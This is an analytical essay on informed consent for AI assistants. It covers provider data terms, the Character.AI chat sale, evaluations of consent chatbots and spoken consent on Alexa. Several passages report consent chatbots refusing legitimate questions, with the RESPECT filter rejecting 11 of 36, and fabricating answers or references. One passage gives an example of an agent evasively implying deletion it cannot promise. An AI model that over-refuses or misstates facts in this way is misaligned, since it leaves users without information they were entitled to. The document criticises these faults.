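The two companies also differ on storage. OpenAI keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, then removes them within 30 days. It may keep them longer for security or legal reasons, or if it has already stripped them of identifying details and separated them from the account for training. Anthropic keeps data for five years if the user allows training. A user deciding whether to allow training therefore needs to understand that the same setting also affects how long Anthropic keeps their data.

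A court can also override a deletion promise made in good faith. In 2025, a judge in the copyright case brought by The New York Times and others against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve deleted chats that it had promised users it would erase. OpenAI called the plaintiffs' demand sweeping and unnecessary, and assured users that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the stored data.

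Users who want their data removed also need to delete an assistant's memories, the details it carries from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI's policy lists saved memories separately from conversations, so deleting an embarrassing chat may not delete what the assistant saved from it.

Such policies do not make clear whether people read users' chats. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor content for misuse, and Anthropic refers to safety review, but "monitor" and "review" could each mean software or a person reading. Contract workers told Business Insider that they had read Meta AI users' chats, and a user would want to know that people were reading them.

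OpenAI may share personal data with the vendors that help run its services, and with authorities when the law requires it or when OpenAI decides that someone has broken its terms. Anthropic's July 2026 revision added details about the data it exchanges with another company when a user connects that company's service. What users need to understand about sharing can also depend on where they live and whether they pay. In the United States, according to The Keyword, OpenAI revised its policy on 30 April 2026 to disclose that it shares cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners, and marketing cookies are on by default for free users.

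The terms keep changing, so any list of key points needs a date and someone responsible for revising it. Anthropic's page lists seven updates between December 2024 and July 2026, most of them minor, and ConductAtlas recorded another in September, mainly affecting Korean users.

### Turning clauses into key points

A key point is one fact in the terms that a user must understand for the consent to count, worded so that someone can test whether the user understands it. To find the key points in a policy like OpenAI's, a provider can first list what each clause allows it to do. It can drop whatever any user would expect, such as using a card number to collect a subscription. It must keep whatever the user is being asked to permit, since even the most lenient accounts of consent require people to know that. Of the rest, it should keep the facts that contradict what people usually believe, could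 leave them worse off, or would make some of them refuse or change a setting.

Each key point should be specific enough that a user could answer a question about it wrongly. "To improve and develop our Services" is too vague because it could cover almost anything a company does, whereas "We train our models on your chats unless you turn this off" is either true or false. A clause that contains two facts should become two points, or one point with the less important fact available as an explanation. Under OpenAI's deletion clause, for instance, deletion takes up to 30 days and some data stays longer. Most people need the first fact, but someone about to discuss a lawsuit needs the second just as much.

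Model terms need attention because consent forms tend to omit them. Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, examined the consent documents of 114 trials involving AI that were available on the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov in June 2025. In 66 trials (58%), the form did not disclose what type of AI the trial used or what it was for. The same detail was missing from only 30% of the registry entries, so many research teams had told the registry something they did not tell their participants. Another 21 forms mentioned no risks. Staff may have explained more in person, and the registry may not hold the final versions of the forms. Even so, these teams worked under ethics rules that require disclosure, and a company writing its own terms has less reason to be thorough.

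Su and colleagues propose a checklist for such forms that includes the AI's role and degree of autonomy, its risks and uncertainties, what happens to data after someone withdraws, and a commitment to update people as the system changes. These items are sensible, but the checklist's reading standard is too lenient. It allows text at a first-year college level, while Emanuel and colleagues cite an estimate that 54% of American adults read below a sixth-grade level.

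In some places people may not know that a machine is involved. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, describe tuberculosis screening in Tanzania in which software classifies chest X-rays, sometimes with no clinician checking the result, and nobody tells the patients. In Ghana, they write, phone companies and health platforms offer symptom-checking chatbots whose users may be unable to tell from the screen that an AI is assessing them. They infer this from how the systems are deployed and did not survey patients, so it is unknown how many are mistaken. A provider could tell patients in one sentence that a machine is involved.

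The list below is for the budgeting assistant that Maya, Daniel and Ruth were asked to accept. Suppose it can now connect to a bank account, remembers details between chats, and trains on chats by default.

| Key point | Mistaken belief it must displace |
|---|---|
| You are talking to software. No financial adviser checks its answers before you see them. | A qualified person is involved somewhere. |
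| It can be wrong and sound certain, even about these terms. | It looks things up, so what it tells me is correct. |
| We train our models on your chats. You can turn this off. | My chats are used only to answer me. |
| People who work for us, including contractors, may read your chats. | Only a machine sees what I type, or it is confidential, as with a therapist. |
| A chat you delete stays on our systems for up to 90 days. | Deleting a chat erases it at once. |
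| It remembers details between chats. Deleting a chat does not delete the memory. | Each chat starts afresh. |
| Your chats can reveal things you never typed, such as an illness. | It knows only what I tell it. |
| If you connect your bank account, it can read every transaction, and payments it makes count as yours. | It looks only at what I ask about, and the company pays for its mistakes. |
| We give data to companies that work for us, and to the authorities if the law requires it. | Nothing leaves the company. |
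| If we are sold or go bankrupt, the buyer may get your chats. | "We don't sell your data" rules this out. |
| We may replace the model or change these terms. | What I agree to today will stay the same. |

Some entries in the right-hand column are guesses. Researchers have reported the belief about therapists, and Daniel's belief about deletion follows from the ordinary meaning of the word "delete". A provider should check the others by asking a few dozen new users what they think happens to their chats, before showing them any terms. If nearly everyone already knows that the assistant can be wrong, that point can be shorter. If many people think the bank is responsible for the assistant's payments, the list needs another point.

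The number of points a user must grasp should depend on what the agent can do. Eleven suit an assistant with access to someone's money. A recipe chatbot that stores nothing and connects to nothing may need three or four, and a service funded by advertising needs one more, about what advertisers receive. A fixed limit, such as five points, would push the provider towards the mistake of the three-page form, and the provider would probably drop the points most likely to deter users.

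### What chats reveal without being asked

The point about inference is the hardest to believe, because users can see what they typed but not what can be inferred from it. Wang and colleagues tried to measure how much conversations about mental health reveal. They drew 240 profiles from a national American health survey, 80 from each of three levels of psychological distress, and had one language model play each person in a chat with another model acting as a general-purpose chatbot. They instructed the simulated users to speak briefly and keep their personal details private. A separate model then read only the conversation and tried to infer 21 facts about the person, including age, education, occupation and depression severity.

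It could recover between 33% and 41% of each profile. When it inferred a fact, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its first three was right 94.3% of the time. All but one of the 240 conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, and 45% exposed all six that the researchers considered most sensitive. Long conversations and those with very distressed users did not expose noticeably more than others.

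These conversations were about mental health, so it is not surprising that they revealed something about it. The users were also simulated by software, although they disclosed an amount comparable to that in real counselling transcripts. For a budgeting assistant, the more useful finding is that the model still filled in a good part of the profile when the users were instructed to be guarded. A user who never mentions a pregnancy may still suggest one by asking how to budget for a smaller income from March and whether a cot can go on a credit card.

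The key point in the table therefore describes what chats can reveal and is not a promise that the provider won't infer it. If the provider has ruled out using such inferences, for example to set prices, it should tell users so in a separate sentence, but only if it has taken steps to enforce the rule.

### When the company is sold

The point about a sale became urgent within a few weeks for users of Character.AI, a service where people hold long conversations with invented characters. The company filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and set about selling its assets. These included the stored chats of more than 21 million American accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

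TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes the objection that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia filed with the bankruptcy court. They complained that nothing in the plan required a buyer to honour Character.AI's privacy policy, let users delete their data before the transfer, or stopped the buyer from reselling it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that some users had discussed self-harm and eating disorders with "therapist" and "physician" characters, and that the chats would be transferred with IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given flagged users. The company had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

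Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract with the lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, went further, requiring a court order that allowed the data to move without anyone's further consent. Character.AI's promises in the contract about its handling of user consent and privacy expired when the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy commitments for the period after that.

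Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denied selling user data to a data buyer. It said that the chats were moving with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and histories, and that the sale excluded the accounts and data of users under 18. The court scheduled its hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

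The company has a point about continuity, since many users would be upset to lose a character they had talked to for a year, and the character is of little use without its history. But those users agreed to let one company store their conversations, which may end up with another company they did not choose. Some would have talked less freely, or deleted their chats while they could, if they had expected this.

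Other providers could also be sold or go bankrupt. OpenAI tells users in its European policy that their data may pass to a successor in a bankruptcy, but this appears in the middle of a long list of recipients. Anthropic tells users "We don't sell your data", which an ordinary reader could easily take to cover a sale of the whole company. Character.AI's users had read a similar promise. An agent that repeats such a promise should immediately explain what would happen to the user's data if the provider were sold, even if the company is thriving.

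### Uses that nobody has thought of yet

No list of terms can be complete, because companies will find uses for today's chats that they have not yet imagined. Someone who typed a diary into a chatbot in 2023 could not have learned from the terms what models in 2026 could extract from it. If consent requires understanding what one permits, it is unclear how users could consent to such uses.

Biobanks have the same problem, since they collect tissue for studies that nobody has designed yet. Their usual solution is broad consent, in which donors agree to a general kind of future research under stated conditions. An ethics committee typically reviews each study, and donors can withdraw. The GDPR's preamble accepts a similar arrangement for scientific research. Donors who give broad consent do not know what the studies will be, but they can understand who will decide, within what limits, and how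 to withdraw. People accept a similar arrangement when they let somebody else manage their savings.

Broad consent is reasonable because someone other than the researcher who wants the samples decides whether the use is acceptable. A chatbot company that asks to use chats for "improving our services" usually decides for itself what counts as an improvement, so it cannot simply adopt broad consent. Users can still agree to such a request, but they should know that the company makes that decision.

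It also matters whether a use is really unknown. If a company plans to train on its chats next spring, or is negotiating with a buyer, an agent that mentions only "possible future uses" is withholding information, as Millum and Bromwich's researcher did when she kept quiet about risk C. Even when the details are unknown, a provider can tell people what is foreseeable, such as that software will probably be able to infer more from old chats in five years than it can now.

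Researchers often don't tell participants the rules for handling their data. Of the 114 consent forms that Su and colleagues examined, 52 did not explain whether the data might be reused in future research, 31 allowed reuse without asking again, 23 required new consent, and 8 ruled out reuse. Fifty-one forms did not explain what would happen to the data of someone who withdrew, and only 4 offered the participant a choice.

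Where possible, it is better to ask users again when a new use for their data comes up. Anthropic did this in 2025 when it began training on consumers' chats, and it applied the new terms only to new or resumed conversations. Old chats stayed under the terms people had accepted when they wrote them, but resuming one brought it under the new terms. People could easily do this without noticing, and an agent could have warned them as they reopened the chat.

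Asking too often brings back the reflexive approval that Meta's executives worried about with Muse. Asking before each new use also depends on the company keeping its word, and a bankruptcy court may let a buyer start a new use without asking anyone. For the budgeting assistant, an honest key point might read: "We may find new uses for your chats. We will ask you before we start, and if you refuse we will leave your old chats out. A company that bought us might not keep this promise." If the provider cannot truthfully include the second sentence, it is asking for permission without limits, and its agent should tell the user that before asking for consent.

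## Explaining terms and answering questions in a text chat

Once a provider has listed its key points, its agent has to explain them and answer the user's questions. Users seldom phrase their questions in the wording of the terms. Someone who wants to know how long a company keeps deleted chats may type "so it's gone, right?", and the agent has to connect that question to a clause on retention.

### How a consent chatbot works

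The earliest consent chatbots did not use language models. Goldschmitt and colleagues found one study from before ChatGPT, in which a rule-based chatbot led patients through the consent process and offered extra information on request. Patients liked setting their own pace, but such a chatbot can answer only the questions its designers thought of.

Most newer designs let a language model write the answers and try to limit it to approved text. Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026), in *RESPECT*, describe in detail one built at Stanford for people deciding whether to join a study of cognitive training for those at risk of cognitive impairment.

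Building the chatbot starts with the source documents. For RESPECT, the researchers took the consent form their ethics board had approved and wrote 36 questions with model answers, covering who could join, payment, risks and benefits, what the study involved, and its results. A provider would use its current terms, its key points and, ideally, the settings in the user's own account. The chatbot cannot explain a clause that is missing from these documents, and it will give outdated answers if the provider forgets to replace an old version, however good the model is.

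A filter screens out questions the chatbot should not answer. RESPECT's filter is a classifier, a small program that sorts items into categories. The researchers trained it on the 36 answerable questions and on 50 that the consent form could not answer. If it rejects a question, the chatbot says it does not know and suggests contacting the study team.

Next, in the retrieval step, the software converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so two questions with similar meanings get similar numbers even if they share no words. It then picks the three stored questions closest to the user's and fetches their answers. For example, it can fetch a passage about deletion when a user asks "is it gone if I bin it?"

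The language model receives the user's question with the three fetched answers and writes a reply. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The reply can still be wrong, because the software may fetch the wrong answers or the model may add something they do not contain.

Some questions need a person to answer them, but RESPECT only tells people whom to contact and leaves them to do it themselves. A proper hand-over would send the question and the conversation so far to a member of staff, and tell the user when to expect a reply. The agent should also wait to ask for consent until the reply arrives or the user no longer wants it, because an answer that comes after the user has accepted is too late to inform the decision.

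In a simpler design, the provider skips retrieval and puts the whole document into the model's instructions, where the model finds the relevant parts. This removes the risk of fetching the wrong passage, but the model alone then decides which questions to refuse.

### A chatbot compared with a form

*Inform the uninformed* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports an early controlled experiment on whether explaining terms and answering questions in a chat helps people understand. Its chatbot, Rumi, gave prepared answers because the researchers did not trust the language models of the time to stay accurate. They wrote questions and answers themselves, then had 54 people ask Rumi as many questions as they could think of, which brought the collection to more than 200 pairs. GPT-3, a language model, suggested other ways of phrasing them, and the researchers checked every suggestion by hand. When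 Rumi was unsure what someone meant, it offered similar questions that it could answer.

The researchers used a website for paid research volunteers to invite Americans to a survey on problematic social media use. Some versions of the survey asked only for opinions about other people, while the most sensitive asked about participants' own habits and account names. The researchers randomly assigned each person to go through the consent form alone or with Rumi, which presented the same text one section at a time and twice asked whether they had any questions. The analysis covered 238 people, 119 in each group.

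| Average result | Form | Rumi |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on consent | 1.2 min | 7.8 min |
| Comprehension score | 46% | 61% |
| Recall of two odd details planted in the text (out of 2) | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Trusted the researcher with their data (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.60 |
| Saw the researcher as a partner (1–7) | 3.63 | 4.26 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 5.04 | 5.15 |

All the differences in the table except the last were statistically significant or, for time, too large to need a test. The figures do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the chatbot promoted "feelings of agency". Participants did feel on more equal terms with the researcher, and they later gave better answers to the survey's open questions.

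A gain of 15 percentage points is large for a change that did not alter the text, but it is harder to know what caused it. Rumi's users asked 449 questions, over half of them about the study itself, and got answers to 389. They also spent six times as long on the consent process as the people with the form, who took little more than a minute. Some or all of the gain may have come from slowing people down, which a web page could do without a chatbot. Xiao and colleagues set out to test the whole package and acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of its parts.

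The analysis excludes eighteen people who left Rumi before finishing the consent process and eight who left the form. If impatient people were more likely to quit, their absence could have raised the Rumi group's average score, but this probably accounts for only part of the gain. Even if the ten additional people who left Rumi had finished and scored zero, the group's average would have been about 56%.

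Rumi's users got nearly four in ten comprehension questions wrong, even though the questions were multiple-choice and people could guess some of the answers. The participants were fluent English speakers used to reading on a screen, unlike the volunteers for whom researchers in The Gambia tested a multimedia consent tool. Payment also matters, because Rumi's users received extra pay for the additional time, whereas people aren't paid to spend eight minutes on the terms of a budgeting app.

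The rise in trust benefits a university that handles data carefully, but a careless company could get the same rise from a friendly chatbot without giving users any better reason to trust it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people might instead have their own consent chatbot, which would read forms for them, keep the conversation private and put questions to the researcher. The provider would then no longer control the explanation, although it would still decide how to answer questions.

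### Trials with patients

Hospitals have since tried language models in real consultations. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (2026) covers 33 studies of AI in consent to medical treatment. In 18 of them, researchers gave a chatbot questions that patients commonly ask and had the answers rated, usually by doctors. Another 10 were about writing consent documents. Only five examined software that took part in the consent process with patients or people playing patients.

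The review appeared in September 2026, but its search dates from 3 February 2025, so the models are old. The chatbots in the five consent studies ran on GPT-3 or GPT-4. The review also reports three randomised trials in its text but lists four in a table. The extra one is a trial of decision software for knee patients, which the text never describes among the results.

Aydin and colleagues' trial in Turkey is the only one of the four with a reported gain in patients' own understanding. It compared people who had a doctor explain coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, with people who could ask GPT-3 questions. According to the review, the GPT-3 group understood the risks significantly better, and the two groups were about equally satisfied. The review does not give the scores, so the size of the difference is unclear.

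*Real-world utility of ChatGPT in pre-vasectomy counselling* (Chung, Sidhom and colleagues, 2025) describes a Canadian trial with 18 patients, nine in each group. All of them saw a doctor, and one group also used ChatGPT. Doctors rated the ChatGPT group's understanding at 8.8 out of 10, compared with 6.7 for the other group, and the ChatGPT group's consultations were about three minutes shorter. But these ratings are doctors' impressions, not comprehension scores, and a patient who has picked up the right vocabulary from a chatbot may seem well informed without knowing how likely the operation is to fail.

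*ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process* (Gan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in China that enrolled 60 people awaiting knee replacements and analysed 55. In one group, doctors shortened each question to 20 words or fewer, staff rather than patients typed it into GPT-4, and the doctors checked and interpreted the reply. After giving consent, these patients were less anxious than the other group, averaging 10.5 against 12.8 on a standard hospital anxiety scale, and more satisfied with the explanation. The researchers did not test what patients had understood, so the lower anxiety could reflect either a better grasp of the operation or soothing but incomplete answers.

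*Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that the review's text does not discuss. The trial tested software that estimated each patient's chances of benefit and complications from a knee replacement and asked about their preferences. It did not involve a chatbot. Both groups received the same educational material. The 69 patients who also received the estimates scored 68.9 on a measure of how well the decision had been discussed, compared with 48.8 for the other 60. This is good evidence that personal predictions improve a consultation, but it has little bearing on whether software can explain a document.

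In its discussion, the review cites Aydin's, Chung's and Jayakumar's trials together as showing better understanding among patients who used AI. Only Aydin's does.

The fifth study, *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Surgical Consent* (Teasdale, Mills and Costello, 2024), was a simulation that asked 86 people to imagine they were about to have their tonsils out and to discuss the operation with GPT-4 for 15 to 20 minutes. The participants included nurses and surgical staff, who already knew a good deal. The study had no comparison group and no comprehension test, so the 71% mentioned earlier shows only how many felt sufficiently informed. Fewer (42%) felt reassured about data security. Some participants complained that the chatbot could not tell whether they were following and adjust its explanation.

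Among the other studies in the review, Trapp and colleagues found that 94% of patients considered GPT-4's answers to questions about prostate radiotherapy easy to understand, although the answers scored 24 on a readability scale where health materials should reach 60. In Shah and colleagues' study, asking ChatGPT to simplify its answers lowered their reading level from twelfth grade to seventh grade without loss of quality. Stroop and colleagues asked ChatGPT 139 questions about spinal surgery and found serious medical errors in 1.3% of the answers. They judged 31% too general, which suggests that vagueness was a much more common fault than serious error even in 2023 and 2024.

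Work outside the review's search has not yet settled the question. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* describes the use of ChatGPT with document retrieval during consent consultations, under a doctor's supervision. *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* reports another randomised trial of software that predicts the results of knee surgery. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a narrative review, finds that the evidence for consent assisted by language models still consists mainly of simulations and document analyses, and that the strongest evidence of better comprehension is for conventional interactive tools. Given this and Rumi's results, much of the benefit probably comes from involving people in the explanation, whatever software provides it.

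### Which questions to refuse

A consent chatbot that answers every question will eventually answer one it should decline, such as "would you join if you were me?", but one that refuses too readily leaves people no better informed than the consent form did. Giorgi and colleagues designed their evaluation of RESPECT to measure both faults.

The researchers assembled 100 adversarial questions that the chatbot should refuse. Some were too ambiguous to answer, some rested on a false premise, some asked for help with the decision, and the rest concerned the general subject but went beyond the consent form. They also used 36 legitimate questions, reworded from RESPECT's own collection. For comparison, they gave the same questions to GPT-4o-mini, the small version of GPT-4 that RESPECT runs on, with the whole consent form in its instructions.

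| | Adversarial questions refused | Legitimate questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with the whole form | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Retrieval without the filter | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| RESPECT (retrieval and filter) | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Retrieval of random passages | 1.00 | 0.31 |

RESPECT let through three adversarial questions, while the plain model let through ten. It also rejected 11 of the 36 legitimate questions, although all of them were variations on questions its makers had already answered. The filter alone blocked three more adversarial questions and six more legitimate ones.

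Whether this trade-off is justified depends on what people ask and what they are consenting to. Suppose a chatbot should refuse one question in ten. Out of 1,000 questions, RESPECT would wrongly answer about three and the plain model about ten. But RESPECT would also turn away about 275 people with reasonable questions, or about 39 for each bad answer it prevented. That may be justified if a bad answer could lead someone to accept a dangerous drug. It probably isn't for a budgeting app, because many of those 275 people would accept the terms anyway.

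Giorgi and colleagues show the trade-off with what they call a refusal-utility curve. The filter scores how likely each question is to be answerable, and the chatbot refuses any question that scores below a threshold set by the designer. With a high threshold, it refuses nearly all the adversarial questions but also many legitimate ones. With a low threshold, it answers nearly all the legitimate questions but also many adversarial ones. The curve plots the share of legitimate questions answered against the share of adversarial questions refused at each threshold. The area under the curve measures how well the system separates the two kinds of question, and RESPECT's is 0.81, where 0.5 is random sorting and 1 is perfect sorting.

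An ethics board can use the curve to ask for a stricter setting in a riskier study. The area is less useful for choosing between chatbots because it averages over settings that nobody would adopt. A system without an adjustable filter has only a single point, so it has no area. Giorgi and colleagues treat this as a shortcoming, but a provider needs only one good setting, and the plain model's point is already close to the corner.

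A question counted as answered may still have been answered poorly. In a separate accuracy test, the researchers removed each question from RESPECT's collection in turn and then asked it. Another language model judged how closely the replies matched the model answers, and gave RESPECT 0.49 out of 1 and the plain model 0.94. This put RESPECT at a disadvantage, because it could no longer find the right answer, while the plain model could read the whole form. But real users will ask questions that a collection of 36 answers doesn't cover. When the questions were reworded but their answers stayed in the collection, RESPECT scored 0.71 and the plain model 0.90.

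Five members of the research staff then rated RESPECT's answers. Average ratings for accuracy were above 4 out of 5 on every topic, but those for satisfaction were only about 3.8 for the answers on payment and on results. RESPECT avoided giving exact payment figures even when asked directly. No prospective participants took part, so the evaluation does not show whether using RESPECT would help anyone understand a study better. Giorgi and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a randomised study by Bean and colleagues, in which models that did well on medical tasks by themselves did not help members of the public make better decisions.

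For a company's terms, which usually fit into a model's instructions in full, this evidence favours the simpler design, with a narrow filter that catches requests for the agent to make the user's decision. The agent should not refuse an ambiguous question. It can ask what the user means, as a receptionist would.

### Guessing

The hardest questions to handle are reasonable ones that the documents do not answer. A model can say that the documents do not cover the question, or it can make up a plausible answer, as Muse did with the columnist.

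Fabricated references can make a chatbot's guess look well founded. In one study that *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* covers, Kienzle and colleagues put 50 questions about knee replacement to GPT-4, and 37% of the 27 references it gave were fabricated.

GPT-4 is an old model, and inventing a reference differs from inventing a contract clause, so a provider can't use this result to predict how often its own agent will guess. The provider should test this directly by writing fifty questions that its terms don't answer, such as whether a contractor in another country can read a chat, and counting how often the agent makes up an answer. The agent can also show the relevant clause beside each reply, so that users and the provider's staff can see when a reply has no source.

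### "Can you delete this later?"

Daniel, the user who thought that deleted chats disappear at once, is about to paste a bank statement into the budgeting assistant. Before accepting its data terms, he types, "can you delete this later?" The key points on deletion, memory and training are all relevant to his question.

The question is short, and "this" could mean the statement, the whole chat or everything the company holds about him. A search for similar passages could easily find the clause on deleting chats and miss the one on memories, which does not mention deleting chats. The provider has to link the two clauses in its source documents or give the model the full terms.

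A good answer might read: "You can delete this chat whenever you like. We keep it for up to 90 days after that, and anything I've remembered from it stays until you delete that too. Deleting the chat won't undo any training we've already done on it, but you can turn training off now." This opens with what Daniel can do, corrects the belief that probably lay behind his question, and points to a choice he can still make before he pastes anything.

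A wrong answer would be "Yes, just ask me and I'll delete it." The question is leading, and a model that has found a clause headed "Deleting your chats" may answer yes. Daniel would then expect the agent to delete the statement on request, when he might not even be able to delete a chat that way. The filter would not stop this answer, because the question is legitimate, and the measure that Giorgi and colleagues used would count the question as answered.

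The agent could evade the question by replying, "We take your privacy seriously and handle your data in line with our privacy policy." Nothing in this answer is false, and a cautious legal department might prefer it, but Daniel is likely to hear it as a yes. A plain refusal to answer would be better for him. If the agent replied that it did not know and had passed the question to a colleague, he would at least know that he had no answer yet, and could wait for one before sharing his bank statement.

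He might then ask whether his wife's lawyer could obtain the chat in a divorce. If the terms cover this, the agent can tell him that a court may order the company to keep or hand over data, including chats he has deleted. It should also tell him to ask a lawyer what a court would do in his own case.

If the agent gave him the wrong answer and he accepted, the transcript would contain a promise the company did not intend to keep. Staff who found it a month later could search for everyone else who had received the same reply. They should then give each of them the correct answer and ask again for their consent. In the meantime, they should honour the promise by immediately deleting anything those users had asked to delete.

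## Asking for consent by voice and from people who read little

Daniel typed his question about deletion and got a written answer, so he could read it twice before he pasted anything, whereas someone who asks a smart speaker hears the answer once. But speech can also reach people who cannot read a written form. *(Mis-)Informed Consent* (Pervez, Rahat and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 754 million adults worldwide cannot read, two thirds of them women.

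### What speech changes

The best-studied example of spoken consent is Amazon's Alexa. In Amazon's sample conversation, a customer asks a taxi skill for a ride, and the skill explains that it needs her name, location and phone number to find one. Alexa itself then asks whether she gives the skill permission, and tells her to answer "I approve" or "no". If she approves, the booking continues.

A customer asked for consent by voice has little time to think. According to *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?* (2022), Alexa waits eight seconds for a reply by default and then asks again. People learn from the second prompt to answer quickly, although it does not normally end the conversation. The request also comes in the middle of a task, so a customer who refuses has to start again with another skill.

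A listener also can't look back, as she could on a screen. A voice can read out the budgeting assistant's eleven key points, about 145 words, in under a minute. But a user who is still thinking about the contractors when the voice reaches the ninety days will miss that point. An agent can partly make up for this by giving one point at a time, pausing after each, and repeating any point on request. That would take several minutes, which is reasonable before connecting a bank account but far too long before ordering a taxi.

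*Consent on the Fly* (2022) notes that customers can go through Alexa's spoken consent request without learning how to withdraw consent, or even that they can. The GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it.

It can also be hard to tell which company is asking. Alexa and the skill speak in the same voice, so a customer can't hear the difference when a skill copies the official question and its permitted answers without going through Alexa. Sabir, S.B. and colleagues (2026) explain in *Privacy by Voice* that Alexa requires permission only when a skill requests details already stored in the customer's Amazon account. A skill can therefore avoid the official question by asking for her phone number in conversation, and she gives it away by answering. Sabir and colleagues interviewed 21 Alexa users in the United States, most of them with a degree. About half did not know that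 outside companies made the skills and received their information. One discovered during the interview that the "brown noise" she played was not part of Alexa.

Another interviewee worried that Alexa might hear his "no" as a "yes", and a third pointed out that a smart speaker takes answers from anyone in the room. Amazon offers voice profiles to tell household members apart, but earlier research found that voice assistants often misidentify the speaker. Other people in the room can also hear the question, which matters if it concerns an illness or a debt.

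### What experts recommend and what listeners prefer

Seymour, Coté and Such (2023), in *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*, asked eight experts from universities, industry and government what spoken consent should include. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate statements anonymously, see one another's ratings and comments, and can then revise their ratings. The researchers drew 41 statements from data protection law, earlier studies of consent and research-ethics guidance. The experts scored each statement from 1 to 5 for relevance, how easily a platform could act on it, and how usable it would be for customers. In a second round they reconsidered the statements that had divided them most, and the researchers then asked them further questions individually.

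Seven statements scored highly on all three scales in the first round. The experts wanted the request to come in a voice clearly distinct from the skill's, to require a clear yes, to explain how to withdraw, and to disclose whether the skill would track the customer on the platform or elsewhere online. They also wanted platforms to provide a voice command that revokes access, to require a privacy policy from every skill that uses spoken consent, and to check regularly that the links to those policies still work.

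The experts disagreed about how much to say aloud. Several thought that a spoken request containing everything the GDPR requires would be too long to use, so a short request backed by a written policy was most likely. The experts liked letting customers ask questions, but doubted that developers could build an assistant that answered accurately. That doubt was reasonable in 2022, but today it is more a question of how many wrong answers and needless refusals a provider will accept, as the RESPECT evaluation showed. Like Meta's executives with Muse, the experts worried about asking too often, and they saw little use in having people renew their consent regularly.

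Seymour and colleagues also noticed that Alexa asks for permission even when the company is not relying on consent. A taxi firm needs an address to send a taxi, so its legal basis for collecting the address is probably its contract with the customer. A customer who says no to the request may wrongly believe that she has stopped the firm from collecting the data. Two of their six recommendations follow from this. Platforms should ask for consent only when consent is the legal basis, and should tell customers at the start if they cannot use a service without sharing data. Two more recommendations aim to reduce the number of decisions people have to make, by setting defaults that match what most people find acceptable and by giving third parties more scope to consent on people's behalf.

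The other two are a voice command for withdrawing consent and more responsibility for platforms over the skills they host. In support of the latter, Seymour and colleagues cite a study whose researchers reported to Amazon 246 skills with problematic data practices. About 40% of those skills still had problems a year later.

These are the opinions of eight people, and the study did not test any of them on customers. Sabir and colleagues tested one, the distinct voice, and their participants disliked it.

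From their interviews, they identified five factors that affect how people see a spoken privacy notice:

- context, or whether the skill needs the information for its task
- control, or whether the notice waits for an answer or only informs
- timing, before the skill asks for the information or after the customer has given it
- modality, meaning sound alone or sound with a notification on the phone
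- the voice that delivers the notice.

They combined these into 20 workable designs and filmed each one with a skill that keeps a to-do list. The notice lasted about ten seconds and warned that the skill would request personal information and send it to its developers. They recruited 160 American owners of home assistants. Half watched the skill ask for a phone number so that it could text reminders, and the other half watched it ask for a home address, which a to-do list does not need, to "complete the profile". Each person saw the skill without a notice and then with five of the designs, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they would like Alexa to adopt each design. The table shows the average ratings for some of the sound-only designs.

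| Notice | Phone number (needed) | Home address (not needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa's voice, before the request, waits for an answer | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Alexa's voice, before the request, only informs | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Different voice, before the request, waits for an answer | 3.33 | 3.30 |
| Different voice, before the request, only informs | 2.62 | 3.25 |
| Alexa's voice, after the customer has answered, only informs | 3.18 | 2.93 |

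People preferred to hear the notice in Alexa's own voice rather than a different one, and before the request rather than after it. Both preferences were statistically significant for both kinds of information. Neither adding a phone notification nor waiting for an answer made a clear difference, although the experiment's design made it hard to separate the effect of waiting from that of timing. Participants split over how often they wanted to hear a notice: 63 chose only the first time they used a skill, and 60 chose every time a skill asked for personal information.

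The experts wanted a second voice so that customers could recognise the official request, but the users found a second voice unpleasant. In the videos, the skill spoke in Alexa's voice, so a notice in another voice sounded like a stranger interrupting. One interviewee had suggested the reverse, in which skills use other voices and Alexa keeps its own. This might satisfy both groups, because customers would hear the warning in the voice they prefer and could notice imitation more easily, but the test did not include it.

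The ratings also show only which notices people liked. Sabir and colleagues did not test whether listeners could say afterwards who would receive the phone number.

Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, had 343 British adults read or listen to a permission request from an imaginary app, at one of three levels of intrusiveness. People rated the spoken requests about as clear as the written ones, but were less willing to accept the spoken request at the middle level. Each version was misunderstood by some people. The least intrusive request stated that the app would delete the data after the conversation, yet some participants still wanted to know how long it would keep their data. Listeners could replay the recording as often as they liked, so people who hear a request once from a speaker at home probably take in less.

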